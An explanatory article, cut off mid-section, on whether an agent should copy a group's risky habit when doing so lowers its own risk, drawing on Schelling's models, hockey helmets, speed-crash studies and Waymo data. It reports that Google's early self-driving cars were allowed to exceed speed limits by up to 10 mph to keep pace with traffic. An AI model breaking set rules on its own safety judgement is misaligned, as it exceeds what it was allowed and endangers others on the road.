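# Should AI agents copy a group's risky behaviour when doing so makes them safer?

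## How copying a risky group can be safer for one and worse for all

A member of a group can sometimes reduce its own danger by doing the dangerous thing that everyone around it does. The standard example is a motorway where the limit is 110 kilometres an hour but nearly all the traffic moves at 130. Cars keep closing in behind a driver who stays at 110 and changing lanes to get past, so that driver may be less likely to crash after speeding up to 130. Yet if everyone drove at 110, there would be fewer crashes, and they would be milder. Economists have worked on problems like this since at least the 1970s. People who build AI systems now face them in practice, because a self-driving car or a trading program also acts among others whose habits it did not choose. Its makers may also build the same choice into thousands of copies.

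The motorway example involves two kinds of risk. Local risk is the risk that an agent and whoever it acts for face from the agent's own choice, given what the others are doing. Collective risk is the average risk across everyone affected, given what the whole group does. A driver who speeds up to join the flow may lower local risk but make the road slightly more dangerous for everyone else by adding one more fast car. Economists call that added danger an externality, meaning an effect of an agent's choice on others that the agent does not bear. An agent is matching the group if it makes the risky choice because most others make it, and holding a safer standard if it makes the safer choice although most others do not.

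An equilibrium is a pattern of choices in which no agent would gain by changing its own choice alone. Calling a pattern an equilibrium doesn't mean it is good. In *Micromotives and Macrobehavior*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1978) gave the example of a hanged man, whose body is in equilibrium once it stops swinging, though nobody would conclude that the man is all right. Some groups have two equilibria, a good one and a bad one, with a tipping point between them. Once the share of the group making one choice reaches that point, the others start to do better by switching to it.

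### Schelling's hockey players

The best-known treatment of the problem, Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), opens with the reasons professional hockey players gave for not wearing helmets. *Newsweek* had looked into the question after Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins was hit on the head with a hockey stick in 1969. Bobby Hull, the Chicago star, blamed vanity. Many players thought a helmet would make them less effective, and others feared ridicule. One unnamed player said it was foolish to go without a helmet but that he did so "because the other guys don't"; if the league made everyone wear one, he added, "nobody would mind". Don Awrey said that seeing Green had convinced him to wear a helmet whatever anybody thought, but Schelling noted that people who watched the games on Boston television knew he did not wear one.

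These people would accept a rule but would not follow it on their own. Schelling used a simplified model to show how that can be reasonable. In the model, everyone is alike and has the same two options, and a person's payoff from either option depends only on how many others choose each one. He then drew a graph with the number of people making one of the choices on the horizontal axis and a line for each choice showing the payoff to a person who makes it.

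At any point along the diagram's axis, the higher line marks the choice that leaves a person better off, given what everyone else is doing. The slope of the lines shows how much each person gains or loses from other people's choices (the externality), and the gap between the lines shows how much a person's own choice affects them, which Schelling called the "internality". He added a dotted line for the average across the group, which often peaks away from the point where the group would settle.

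In some of these diagrams the lines cross, so that each choice is better for a person when most others make it. The group can then settle on either choice. If it settles on the worse one, people are trapped, in Schelling's phrase, with "everyone waiting for the others to switch". In a footnote, he gives the example of weapons. A person may prefer to be armed if everybody else is, and unarmed if nobody else is. This is closer to the motorway example than the helmet one is, because people arm themselves for safety.

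### Two risk lines and a 60% threshold

A numerical example illustrates the crossing case. Every driver on a road goes either slow or fast, and x is the share who go fast, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (everybody). Risk is measured in crashes per million miles. The figures are invented, so they aren't evidence about real roads.

Risk to a slow driver = 2 + 6x

Risk to a fast driver = 5 + x

A slow driver faces a risk of 2, the ordinary hazard of driving, when everyone else is slow too. That risk climbs steeply as others speed up, because each fast car is one more vehicle coming up from behind. A fast driver among slow ones faces a risk of 5, because speeding and passing slow cars are both dangerous. That risk rises only to 6 when everyone is fast, because collisions are worse but there is hardly anyone left to overtake.

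The two risks are equal when 2 + 6x = 5 + x, which gives 5x = 3, or x = 0.6. Going slow is safer for the individual when less than 60% of the traffic is fast, and going fast is safer when more than 60% is.

| Share of drivers going fast | Slow driver's risk | Fast driver's risk | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 30% | 3.8 | 5.3 | 4.25 |
| 60% | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 90% | 7.4 | 5.9 | 6.05 |
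| 100% | 8.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Both ends of the table are equilibria. If everyone is slow, each driver's risk is 2, and one who speeds up alone goes from 2 to 5. If everyone is fast, each driver's risk is 6, and one who slows down alone goes from 6 to 8. Nobody in the fast crowd has a selfish reason to slow down, although every one of them faces three times the risk they would face on the slow road. (At exactly 60% no driver gains by switching either, but the balance there is like that of a pencil on its point.)

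Where the traffic ends up depends on how many drivers are fast at the start. With half of them fast, a slow driver's risk is 5 and a fast driver's is 5.5, so drivers who care about safety slow down. That makes slowing down even more attractive to the rest, and traffic drifts towards everyone being slow, with an average risk of 2. With 70% fast, the risks are 6.2 for a slow driver and 5.7 for a fast one, so the same drivers drift towards everyone being fast, with an average risk of 6. Traffic moves to one extreme or the other because each choice becomes more attractive as more drivers make it. Economists call such choices strategic complements.

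One extra fast driver on an all-slow road adds 3 points to that driver's own risk and 6 points in total to everyone else's, spread so thinly that no one would notice. A driver who slows down alone in an all-fast crowd takes on 2 extra points of risk and relieves the others of only 1 point in total, so total risk rises. It takes a sizeable group of slow drivers to bring it down. This result depends on the numbers. If the fast driver's risk were 3 + 3x instead, the lone slow driver's risk would still go from 6 to 8, but the others' risk would fall by 3 points in total. The driver's own risk rises by the same amount in both cases, but slowing down alone reduces total risk only in the second.

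Real drivers care about arriving on time as well as about crashes, and they are not all alike. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 that when people differ in how many others must act before they will, a slight change in the make-up of a group can produce a large change in what the whole group does, so one crowd may riot while an almost identical one goes home. Schelling also wrote that every equilibrium in his paper should be read as a "potential equilibrium", because the diagrams leave out the order in which people choose, what they can see of one another, whether they can change their minds, and the influence of custom.

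### Patterns that look the same from outside

An observer who sees a motorway full of speeding cars, with nobody slowing down, cannot tell from that alone that the lines cross, because at least three other explanations fit the same observation.

This situation is most often confused with the prisoner's dilemma, in which the risky choice is better for each person whatever the others do. In Schelling's version for many people, each person has a choice that is always best for them, but each is better off the more the others forgo it, and all are better off if everyone forgoes it than if no one does. The road example would become a dilemma if a slow driver's risk were 3 + 6x and a fast driver's were 2 + 4x, where x is the share of drivers going fast. Driving fast would then be safer for each driver in any traffic, yet everyone's risk would be higher if all drove fast (6) than if all drove slowly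 (3). Speed is unlikely to work this way, but vehicle weight plausibly does, since a heavy car protects its occupants in most collisions, whatever the others drive, and hits those others harder.

The difference matters most when someone tries to change the group's behaviour. On the road with crossing lines, drivers only need to switch together once. After most of them have slowed down, driving slowly is safer for each of them, so they keep doing it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each driver gains by breaking the agreement from the first day onward, so somebody has to enforce it permanently. Schelling made this the main division in his classification, and called the prisoner's dilemma only "a special, but not very special, subclass" of the situations that need enforcement.

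Schelling never drew the lines that would show which of the two the hockey case is. EconPort's *Why do hockey players support helmet rules*, a page for economics teachers, models the choice as a game between two teams and concludes that it is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each team does better without helmets whatever the other team does. A 2005 column in the Taipei Times argues similarly that a player without a helmet helps the team win by seeing and hearing a little better, or by frightening opponents more, until the other side does the same, which removes the advantage and leaves only the injuries.

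If that were right, players should go back to playing without helmets once a helmet rule is lifted. The National Hockey League came close to testing this in 1992, when it made helmets optional for everyone, apparently hoping that fans would recognise the stars more easily on television. Since 1979 it had required them for players who signed their first professional contract after June 1 of that year. Five veterans were already playing without helmets when the rule was lifted. According to The Hockey News' *The NHL's Five Most Memorable Gimmicks from the 1990s*, only one other player took his off, Greg Smyth of the Calgary Flames, for three games by one account and ten by his own. The rule hadn't caused most of the switch to helmets either, since only about 30% of players still went without one in the 1978–79 season, before the rule existed, according to The Hockey News' *Helmet Holdouts*.

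This fits two equilibria much better than it fits a prisoner's dilemma, but it isn't conclusive, because the helmets had changed too. Vintage Detroit's *A short, heads-up history of the Hockey helmet* describes the early ones as uncomfortable and ill-fitting, and says that ventilation, comfort and visibility improved in the 1970s. A player in 1992 may have kept his helmet on because everybody else did, or because it was good enough by then that he would have worn it anyway. An earlier episode is just as ambiguous. In the late 1930s Jack Adams, who ran the Detroit team, ordered all his players to wear helmets, and one by one they gave them up. One team may have been too small a share of the league to change what was normal, but the players themselves complained that the helmets were confining.

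The other half of the story, that players wanted a helmet rule, is also weakly supported. The Taipei Times column says players nearly always voted for one in secret ballots, but it gives no source. Gray's *NHLers Oppose Mandatory Helmet Rule* collects newspaper remarks from 1979 that suggest the opposite, including one from Doug Wilson of Chicago, who disliked helmets and thought he played better without one.

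On any of these readings, though, playing without a helmet doesn't protect the player's head. He gains an edge in the game, comfort, or the respect of other players, but he is less safe. The motorway driver, by contrast, is supposed to gain safety. The helmet example therefore shows only how each member of a group can stick to a habit that most of them would be glad to drop.

A driver might also copy the traffic because the others may know more. Someone new to a road, seeing everyone at 130, could reasonably conclude that the bends are gentle and the surface good. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* lists several papers on this kind of copying as related but different work, including Abhijit Banerjee's 1992 model of herd behaviour and the paper of the same year by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch on informational cascades, in which people treat earlier choices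 as evidence and may end up ignoring what they know themselves. In these models, other people's choices are clues to the danger but do not change it. In principle, a full and reliable survey of the road would tell the two cases apart. It would remove the reason to copy if that reason was information, but not where the lines cross, because a driver who knows both formulas still does better to speed up once more than 60% of the traffic is fast.

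Social pressure can also keep a risky habit going without making anyone safer. Frank Mahovlich, who played for Detroit, admitted in the 1960s that other players had called those who put on helmets "chicken", as Vintage Detroit recounts. Such pressure can produce tipping points of its own, since the jeering fades as more people put helmets on. A rule can remove the pressure just by taking away the choice. Schelling pointed out that a helmet worn by choice may look cowardly, while nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing the batting helmet that his league requires. On the motorway, a driver may similarly speed up to stop the car behind from flashing its lights. If that doesn't lower the chance of a crash, it has only made the drive more pleasant. Software doesn't feel embarrassed, though its passengers may, and a designer who lets a car speed to spare them a few angry looks should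 not describe that as a safety decision.

### What a real case would have to show

The claim that a real group is caught in this way combines several claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The claim about local risk compares members of the same crowd. In the example, it compares the lone slow driver's figure of 8 with the figure of 6 for the fast drivers nearby. Crash figures for slow roads and fast roads are not evidence for or against the claim. Figures for slow and fast drivers on the same road are relevant only if the drivers are otherwise alike, for example in age, sobriety and what they were doing at the time. The harm being compared must also be the same, because a choice that makes crashes rarer but deadlier may not lower the agent's risk at all.

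There also has to be evidence that the careful choice is safer for an individual when the rest of the group is careful. Otherwise the case may be a prisoner's dilemma, in which a careful habit would not sustain itself. The claim about collective risk needs separate evidence that compares the whole group under one habit with the whole group under the other. This comparison has to count everyone affected, including people who didn't choose the behaviour, such as pedestrians endangered by speeding drivers.

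Finally, the agent may have more than two options. Schelling found that adding a third can change the outcome. If a middle choice is better for each person than the bad one, even when nearly everyone is making the bad one, people will switch to it. Once enough have switched, the best choice becomes better still for each person, and they move on to that. Nobody stays with the middle choice, but the group would not have left the bad one without it. A driver in fast traffic can usually go a little slower than the rest, keep to the inside lane, or take another road. If one of those is safer than driving at either 110 or 130, then 130 being safer than 110 doesn't justify driving at 130.

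## Is it safer to drive at the speed of surrounding traffic?

The motorway example assumed that a driver doing 110 km/h among cars doing 130 is more likely to crash than one who speeds up to match them. Much of the evidence for this goes back to a single American study, Solomon's *Accidents on Main Rural Highways Related to Speed, Driver, and Vehicle* (1964). It used accident reports on nearly 10,000 drivers who had crashed on 600 miles of main rural highway in eleven states. The roads had two or four lanes but were not freeways, so cars could turn onto them from side roads and driveways. To find normal speeds on these roads, the researchers hid measuring devices on 35 stretches, recorded the speeds of 290,000 drivers, and stopped them farther along for an interview.

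Solomon then calculated a crash rate for each speed. If 10% of drivers went at 40 mph, he assigned 10% of all the miles to that speed, then divided the number of crashed vehicles that had been going at 40 mph by those miles. At around 50 mph, for instance, 911 vehicles crashed by day in 715 million miles, or 127 per 100 million miles. The daytime rate was lowest at about 65 mph and about 100 times as high at 20 mph. He also plotted the rate against how far each vehicle's speed was above or below the average on its stretch of road. The result was a U-shaped curve, now known as the Solomon curve, with its lowest point at the average speed or slightly above it.

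The rear-end collisions in his data fit the same pattern. In about a third of those between two cars, the cars had been travelling at speeds at least 30 mph apart, compared with only 1% of pairs in normal traffic. In 1968 Cirillo found a similar curve for some 2,000 vehicles on interstate highways, according to the US Federal Highway Administration's *Synthesis of Safety Research Related to Speed and Speed Management* (1998). But Cirillo counted only daytime crashes between vehicles going in the same direction. Speed differences are most likely to cause crashes of that kind, so the study could not show whether slower drivers made up for them by having fewer crashes of other kinds, such as running off a bend.

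### Counting the cars that pass

The engineer Ezra Hauer hypothesised in *Accidents, overtaking and speed control* (1971) that unusually slow and unusually fast drivers crash more because they overtake or are overtaken more often. A short calculation shows how overtaking depends on speed.

Suppose a car covers a stretch of road of length L at a steady speed v, which takes it L/v hours. Other cars travel at a higher speed u, taking L/u hours each, and q of them go by any fixed point every hour. A faster car overtakes the slow one if it enters the stretch later and leaves it sooner. To do that, it must enter no more than L/v − L/u hours after the slow car, since otherwise it cannot make up the gap before the end. The number of cars that enter in that time is q × (L/v − L/u). If the other cars are slower instead, the same reasoning gives the number that the first car overtakes, with the two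 terms swapped. One formula covers both cases:

Number of overtakings = q × |L/v − L/u|

If 1,000 cars an hour enter a 15-mile stretch of road and all drive at 60 mph, each takes 15 minutes to cover it. A car at 45 mph takes 20 minutes, so every car that enters in the five minutes after it will pass it. That is 1,000 × 5/60, or about 83 cars. A car at 55 mph takes only 1.4 minutes longer than the rest, and about 23 cars pass it. No one passes a car at 60 mph. A car at 75 mph overtakes 50 others, fewer than the 83 that pass the car at 45 mph, because the faster car spends less time on the road.

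When traffic moves at several speeds, total overtaking is the sum of the formula's results for each group of cars. It is lowest for a driver at the median speed, with as much traffic going faster as slower. A driver who slows down a little is passed by more of the faster cars and passes fewer of the slower ones, so slowing down reduces overtaking only while most of the traffic is slower.

This would produce the crossing lines of the motorway example. If everyone drives at the same speed, whether 60 or 75 mph, no one overtakes, but a single driver who goes faster or slower will often overtake or be overtaken. The amount of overtaking therefore gives no reason to prefer everyone driving at 60, and it may even favour 75. Navon argues in *The paradox of driving speed* that cars pass each other more often when the average speed is lower. With a flow of 1,000 cars an hour, a car at 50 mph among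 cars at 60 is involved in 50 overtakings over 15 miles, while a car at 70 among cars at 80 is involved in 27.

The formula is about overtakings, though, so the Solomon curve follows from it only if overtaking causes a large share of crashes, and the Federal Highway Administration cites figures that make this doubtful. In 1996, fewer than a third of all US crashes, and only 5% of fatal ones, involved two or more vehicles travelling in the same direction. That count misses some overtaking crashes, since a driver who pulls out on a two-lane road may hit an oncoming car. But the most common crash on rural roads is a single vehicle running off the road, and keeping pace with other cars does nothing to prevent that. *Effects of Speed*, a chapter of the US Transportation Research Board's review *Managing Speed*, adds that Hauer's theory as he stated it applies only to stretches of two-lane rural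 road between junctions.

### Why slow cars looked so dangerous

Solomon's study took the speeds of crashed cars from accident reports, where the driver, a police officer or a witness had estimated them. About 21% of the reports gave no speed. *Effects of Speed* describes a 1970 mathematical demonstration by White and Nelson that errors in such estimates can produce a U-shaped curve by themselves.

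Suppose, for example, that speed makes no difference to risk, and that 20 of every 1,000 crashed cars had been going very slowly. If the reports wrongly put 5% of the other 980 in the slowest group, that group grows by 49 cars, and the crash rate of slow cars looks more than three times as high as it is. The rate in the middle of the range hardly changes, because 49 cars are a small share of the crashed cars there. Solomon calculated that the curve would change only slightly if every driver had understated their speed by 5 mph. That calculation covers drivers understating their speeds, but not estimates that are too high for some cars and too low for others.

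Turning vehicles caused a larger distortion. The hidden devices recorded traffic away from junctions, where few vehicles were moving slowly, but the crash reports covered the whole road, including driveways and minor junctions. A driver who braked to 10 mph to turn left and was hit from behind was therefore counted as a slow driver, even though no one could safely make the turn at 50 mph. Solomon accepted that up to half of the crashed vehicles in the range from 10 to 30 mph might have been at intersections, but thought that removing them would not change his basic finding.

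Research Triangle Institute's *Speed and Accidents Volume II* (1970) tested this on the state roads of Monroe County, Indiana. Over 13 months, the team investigated 200 crashes involving 353 vehicles and estimated the vehicles' speeds from physical evidence and interviews. They also took radar readings of traffic at each site under similar conditions, and on one highway a computer logged the cars that drove over wire loops in the road. In 88 of the crashes (44%), at least one vehicle was turning or reacting to a turning vehicle.

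| Speed compared with average traffic | Vehicles in crashes per million miles, all crashes | Same, without turning crashes |
|---|---|---|
| More than 15.5 mph slower | 53.6 | 9.8 |
| 5.5 to 15.5 mph slower | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| Within 5.5 mph | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 5.5 to 15.5 mph faster | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| More than 15.5 mph faster | 11.8 | 9.8 |

The team concluded that the curve was still U-shaped, which is true at the extremes. Without the turning crashes, vehicles going more than 15.5 mph slower than the rest still crashed about 12 times as often as those near the average. But only about 2% of the driving was that slow, so a few wrong estimates would inflate the rate most there. Vehicles going between 5.5 and 15.5 mph slower crashed no more often than those near the average. A car doing 110 km/h among cars doing 130 would fall in this band, since it is about 12 mph slower. The figures give its driver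 no reason to speed up, though the band contained only 20 crashed vehicles and these were ordinary state roads in 1969.

People who drive very slowly may also differ from other drivers. The Federal Highway Administration cites a 1997 study of night-time police stops in which 48% of drivers going at least 10 mph under the limit were drunk, compared with 9% of those going at least 10 mph over it. Police don't stop slow cars at random, so the first figure probably overstates how many slow drivers are drunk. Still, a sober driver who slows down doesn't take on a drunk driver's risk. In Solomon's own data, trucks averaged several miles per hour less than cars. By day they crashed about as often per mile as cars, and at night cars crashed nearly three times as often as large trucks. Truck drivers may be better at driving, but going a little slower than the cars around them did not make them conspicuously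 unsafe.

### Later studies of slower drivers

In 1991 the Australian researchers Fildes, Rumbold and Leening measured the speeds of cars on two city roads and two rural roads without the drivers noticing, then had the drivers stopped and asked about their past crashes. Faster drivers reported more crashes and slower drivers reported the fewest, so driving at the average speed showed no advantage. *Effects of Speed* cautions that the samples were small and the crashes were self-reported. The crashes could also have happened on other roads, where the same people drove differently.

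Kloeden and colleagues avoided that last problem in 1997. They used evidence from the scene to reconstruct the speeds of more than 150 cars in crashes that had injured someone in parts of Adelaide with a 60 km/h limit. They compared each car's speed with the speeds of cars that had passed the same spot without crashing, in the same direction, at the same time of day and on the same day of the week. The risk of being in such a crash roughly doubled with every extra 5 km/h above 60 km/h, but at lower speeds it did not differ measurably from the risk at 60.

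The average speed in Adelaide was also about 60, so a car doing 70 was both fast and faster than the traffic around it, and the study could not show which of these made it dangerous. The result for slow cars is more useful here, because if differing from the traffic were itself a large hazard, cars at 50 should have been in more injury crashes than cars at 60, and they weren't. *Effects of Speed* points out that the study may have missed some of the risk of driving slowly, because it left out crashes without injuries, which are more common at low speeds, and cars that were slowing down before the crash.

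The same group later studied rural roads around Adelaide with limits of 80 km/h or more. Kockelman and Ma (2007) report in *Freeway Speeds and Speed Variations Preceding Crashes, Within and Across Lanes* that a car travelling there at 10 km/h above the average speed had twice the risk of an injury crash, and one at 20 km/h above it had six times the risk. Cars below the average had a lower risk, according to a passage quoted in doc.surf's *Solomon curve*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. SWOV, the Dutch road-safety institute, concludes in *How do speed differences affect road safety* that slower-than-average vehicles have neither a higher nor a lower risk, and notes that older studies included cars manoeuvring at low speed.

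But in 1990 Harkey and colleagues found the U-shaped curve again on roads in Colorado and North Carolina, even after excluding crashes that happened at junctions or involved alcohol. They relied on police estimates of speed, though, so White and Nelson's objection applies to their study too.

### Roads where speeds vary more

Other evidence compares roads instead of drivers. In 1985 the economist Charles Lave used data from 48 states to test whether death rates on each type of road were related to the average speed or to the spread of speeds, which he measured as the gap between the average and the speed that 15% of drivers exceed. On rural interstates and on urban and rural main roads, death rates were higher where the spread was wider. After he accounted for the spread, average speed had no statistically detectable effect on any type of road. SENSE's *The truth about photo radar* (1998),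 a page by a group campaigning against speed cameras, quotes his summary, "Variance kills, not speed." Much like Hauer, he reasoned that more passing means more chances to collide, and he wanted action against slow drivers as well as fast ones.

Emergency-medicine researchers were still using a version of the slogan when Texas raised the limit on part of an interstate to 80 mph, according to University at Buffalo's *Speed Kills, But on Interstates, Speed Variance Is More Deadly* (2006). Studies have also repeatedly found the statistical pattern. Garber and Gadiraju found in 1988 that crash rates in Virginia rose with the spread of speeds on every type of road they examined. *Safety performance metrics for decision making*, a study of main roads in Georgia completed in 2021, found that differences between fast and slow traffic were a better indicator of crashes than any single speed figure.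 *Effects of Speed* reports that several economists reanalysed Lave's question with more factors, such as drivers' ages and alcohol use, and agreed with him about the spread but found that average speed mattered as well. The chapter also reports an objection from Kloeden and colleagues that an even flow may be a sign of a good road and not the cause of its safety, because well-designed roads have room for overtaking and turning, which both keeps speeds even and prevents crashes.

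Even if a wider spread of speeds causes more deaths, it doesn't follow that a slow driver would be safer going faster. Kockelman and Ma credit Davis with showing in 2002 that relationships between speed, variance and crashes across whole roads need not hold for the individual drivers on them. Suppose a driver's risk depends only on their own speed, and doubles with every extra 10 km/h. On one road, everyone does 100 km/h and has a risk of 1. On another, half the drivers do 90, with a risk of 0.5, and half do 110, with a risk of 2. The average speed is the same, but the average risk on the second road is 1.25, so a researcher comparing the two would find more crashes where speeds vary more. Yet the drivers doing 90 are the safest on either road, and any of them who sped up to 110 would be four times as likely to crash.

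Kockelman and Ma looked for the effect directly in 55 crashes that injured or killed someone on six freeways in Orange County, California, in January 1998. They estimated how speeds varied, within and between lanes, in the half hour before each crash. Neither speed nor its variation rose or fell as the crash approached. This is a weak test, because the detectors did not measure speed directly and the researchers had to discard the last two and a half minutes before each crash, when a dangerous difference in speeds would have mattered most. They also could not tell how fast the crashed cars had been going.

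### Where keeping up may still help

On city streets, the Australian studies don't support the idea that a slower driver gains safety by speeding up. The case for speeding up is stronger on two-lane rural roads, where each overtaking can put a car in the path of oncoming traffic, but the Indiana figures show added risk from driving slowly only for vehicles more than 15 mph below the average. On motorways, Cirillo found the most crashes near interchanges, where speeds differ most. A driver joining from a slip road at half the speed of the traffic is in real danger, so speeding up to merge is sensible. This is much weaker support for the claim that a car already on the motorway at 110 km/h should go at 130, because that car can usually keep to the inside lane, among trucks going no faster than it is. The studies neither establish nor rule out a small benefit from speeding up in that situation.

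Any safety benefit from matching the speed of traffic would also have to hold under other measures of harm. The Solomon curve counts vehicles in crashes, whether the crash dented a bumper or killed someone. Solomon also published figures for injuries and deaths, and grouping his daytime figures into wider speed bands shows a different pattern.

| Speed by day | Vehicles in crashes | People injured | People killed |
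|---|---|---|---|
| 38–47 mph | 195 | 59 | 1.4 |
| 48–57 mph | 131 | 59 | 3.3 |
| 58–72 mph | 91 | 55 | 4.2 |
| 73 mph or more | 139 | 175 | 31 |

The average speed on most of these roads was around 50 mph. Per mile driven, drivers in the slowest band were in more than twice as many crashes as those doing 58 to 72 mph, but their crashes injured about as many people and killed only a third as many. The slowest band had only nine deaths, the night figures are less regular, and some of these drivers were on slower roads, so they may not have been driving more slowly than the traffic around them. Even so, the data behind the best-known argument for keeping up with traffic don't show that doing so saved lives.

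### What faster traffic costs everyone

The evidence on collective risk is much firmer. A faster car travels farther before its driver reacts and farther again before it stops. Its kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so a car going 30% faster has 69% more energy in a collision. *Potential Safety Benefits Associated with Speed Limit Compliance* (Campolettano, Kusano and Victor, 2025) gives the example of a head-on collision between two cars on a residential street with a 30 mph limit. The risk of serious injury is 9% if both cars are traveling at the limit. It rises to 18% for both drivers if one car is going 40 mph, and to 32% if both are. A pedestrian, who has no control over the driver's speed, has a 22% risk of serious injury if hit at 30 mph and a 45% risk at 40 mph.

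Researchers have turned the relation between traffic speed and harm into formulas. The best known is the power model, which the Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson proposed in the early 1980s. In its original form, the risk of death on a road changes with the fourth power of the average speed:

Deaths after ÷ deaths before = (new average speed ÷ old average speed)⁴

If the average speed on the example motorway fell from 130 to 110 km/h and the amount of driving stayed the same, deaths would fall by about half, since (110 ÷ 130)⁴ = 0.51. For serious injuries Nilsson used the third power, which gives a reduction of 39%.

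A later paper, *The mathematical relation between collision risk and speed* (European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), 2019), recommends an exponential model instead, in which each extra kilometre per hour multiplies the risk of death by about 1.083. Both models predict a large drop in deaths when speed falls from 100 to 90 km/h, 55% under the exponential model and 34% under the fourth-power formula. For a fall from 130 to 110 km/h, the exponential model predicts 80% fewer deaths. This is probably an overestimate, since ETSC notes that the data on deaths tend to depart from the curve at high speeds.

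These formulas describe what happens when the speed of all the traffic changes. WSP's *Using Speed Crash Models Appropriately* separates them from models of a single vehicle's speed, so a driver who slows down alone from 130 to 110 cannot use the power model to work out how much safer that makes them.

Changes in speed limits provide a more direct test. International Transport Forum's *Speed and Crash Risk* examined eleven cases in ten countries that had changed their limits or introduced speed cameras on a large scale, and found that higher speeds went with more crashes and worse ones. Campolettano and colleagues summarise several others:

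- New York City lowered its default limit from 30 to 25 mph in 2014. Injuries fell by 39% and crashes by 36% on the streets where the limit changed, compared with streets where it didn't.
- Seattle made similar cuts in 2016. The odds that a crash would injure someone fell by 17% downtown, compared with nearby cities, but by only 7% elsewhere in Seattle, which could have been chance.
- In 40 European cities that brought in limits of 30 km/h or 20 mph, crashes fell by 23% on average and deaths by 37%.
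- In the United States between 1993 and 2017, raising a state's maximum limit by 5 mph went with an 8% higher death rate on interstates and freeways, and 3% on other roads.

Cities that lower their limits often redesign streets and step up enforcement at the same time, so the lower limit may not account for all of the improvement. Boston's cut in 2017, also from 30 to 25 mph, reduced the odds of a car exceeding 25 mph by only 3%, but the odds of it exceeding 35 mph by 29%. Still, the results show roads getting safer when limits fall and more dangerous when they rise, which is hard to explain if average speed doesn't matter.

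If speeds vary less in faster traffic, the reduction in overtaking might offset the added danger of driving faster. Baruya and Finch examined both effects on urban roads in Great Britain in 1994. *Effects of Speed* reports that speeds did vary less where traffic was faster, and that this prevented some crashes, but that the higher average speed caused more crashes than the smaller variation prevented.

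### If every driver kept to the limit

Campolettano and colleagues estimated what Phoenix and San Francisco would gain if nobody exceeded the speed limit on streets other than freeways. All three authors work for Waymo, which runs self-driving taxis in both cities. Waymo designs its cars to follow speed limits, so the company has an interest in the answer.

Sensors on Waymo cars recorded the speeds of other vehicles over two dry weekdays in September 2024, on streets with limits from 25 to 45 mph. The researchers excluded congested stretches and used only oncoming vehicles, because drivers behind a Waymo car may have slowed down in response to it. Between 33% and 49% of human drivers were speeding, depending on the type of street.

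The researchers then sorted the human drivers on each type of street into twelve groups by speed and used the exponential model to weight each group by its risk of death. They then replaced the human drivers' speeds with those of the Waymo cars on the same streets. On San Francisco's 30 mph streets, the fastest 27% of human drivers account for 57% of the total calculated risk. No Waymo cars drove that fast, and using their speeds lowers the total by 34%. The researchers applied such reductions to the deaths recorded in 2021 and 2022 and estimated that 82 lives would be saved a year, 75 in the Phoenix area and 7 in San Francisco, or about 30% of the deaths on these streets.

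That figure relies on weights from studies of how deaths change with a road's average speed, but the calculation applies them to groups of drivers going at different speeds on the same road. It therefore assumes that the slowest drivers are the safest, so it isn't evidence against the claim that slow drivers are in danger. Replacing everyone's speed with a Waymo car's also does more than enforce the limit, because it speeds up some of the slowest drivers. A Swedish study that only brought speeding drivers down to the limit, and used only the change in average speed, found a smaller reduction of 20% for the whole country.

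More than half of the estimated 82 lives saved are on Phoenix streets with a 45 mph limit, where the Waymo cars were slightly faster on average than human drivers (42.1 mph against 41.9). The estimated benefit there comes entirely from a narrower range of speeds, mainly from the absence of very fast cars. So a standard of careful driving need not lower the average speed, at least on streets where many people already drive below the limit. But the estimate is for a city where everyone complies. It doesn't measure how much of the benefit the first few careful cars would bring, which depends partly on how other drivers respond to them.

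## What makers program their cars to do in traffic that breaks the rules

Companies that build self-driving cars have to decide in advance whether a car should speed when the traffic does. Google's self-driving car project, which became the separate company Waymo in 2016, at first let test cars exceed the speed limit to keep up with other vehicles, but Waymo's cars now keep to the limit. Tesla's driver assistance lets the driver choose how fast the car may go.

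A company might program a car to break a traffic rule for safety or to save time. Speeding up to match faster traffic can reduce the speed differential, the difference between one vehicle's speed and that of the traffic around it. This may make a crash less likely, though the evidence for this on motorways is weak. The car's behaviour on an empty road helps to show which reason applies. A car that speeds only to match traffic should drop back to the limit there, whereas a car that speeds to arrive sooner can go fastest.

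### Google's 10 mph allowance

In August 2014 Dmitri Dolgov, lead software engineer of Google's self-driving car project, told Reuters during a test drive that the cars could exceed the speed limit by up to 10 mph (16 km/h). They would accelerate to keep up when the vehicles around them were speeding, according to BBC's *Google's driverless cars designed to exceed speed limit*. Dolgov's reason was that research shows sticking to the limit can be dangerous when other cars are going much faster, according to ITS International's *Google's self-driving cars can 'exceed the speed limit to aid safety'* (2014).

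This was a fairly restrained policy of matching the group, since it applied only when other traffic was already speeding and it capped how fast the car could go. On the motorway in the opening example, such a car could have driven at 126 km/h, 4 km/h slower than the traffic instead of 20.

By late 2015 Google was defending the opposite policy, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Should driverless vehicles break the law to increase safety?* It held that a driverless car should keep to the speed limit and rejected claims that this made the car unsafe. But that October, a University of Michigan study had estimated that test cars from Google, Delphi and Audi were about twice as likely as ordinary cars to be in a crash. None of the crashes was the test car's fault, and human drivers often ran into these cars from behind. The newspaper attributed the higher crash rate to the cars following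 the rules closely.

The data were too limited to support that. The test cars had covered 1.2 million miles, against 3 trillion for conventional vehicles, so a few more or fewer crashes would have changed their crash rate considerably. Brandon Schoettle, who co-wrote the study, also suggested a different cause. The cars reacted faster than people do, and sometimes stopped or slowed where a human driver would not, which surprised the drivers behind them. Raising a car's cruising speed by 10 mph doesn't prevent unexpected braking.

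That autumn, a police officer in Mountain View, California, stopped a Google car because traffic was backing up behind it. Fortune (2015) reported that the car was doing 24 mph in a 35 mph zone, which the police department accepted was lawful. The queue formed because the car was driving 11 mph below the limit, so this episode also shouldn't be read as evidence that keeping to the speed limit holds up traffic.

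### Waymo's speed limit policy

Waymo used the sensors on its cars to measure how often other drivers break the speed limit, and published the results in *Past the limit* (2023). The company collected more than a million speed readings over ten weekdays in May 2023, on streets in San Francisco and Phoenix with limits from 25 to 45 mph. Human drivers were over the limit 27% to 47% of the time, depending on the limit, and more than 5 mph over it 7% to 21% of the time.

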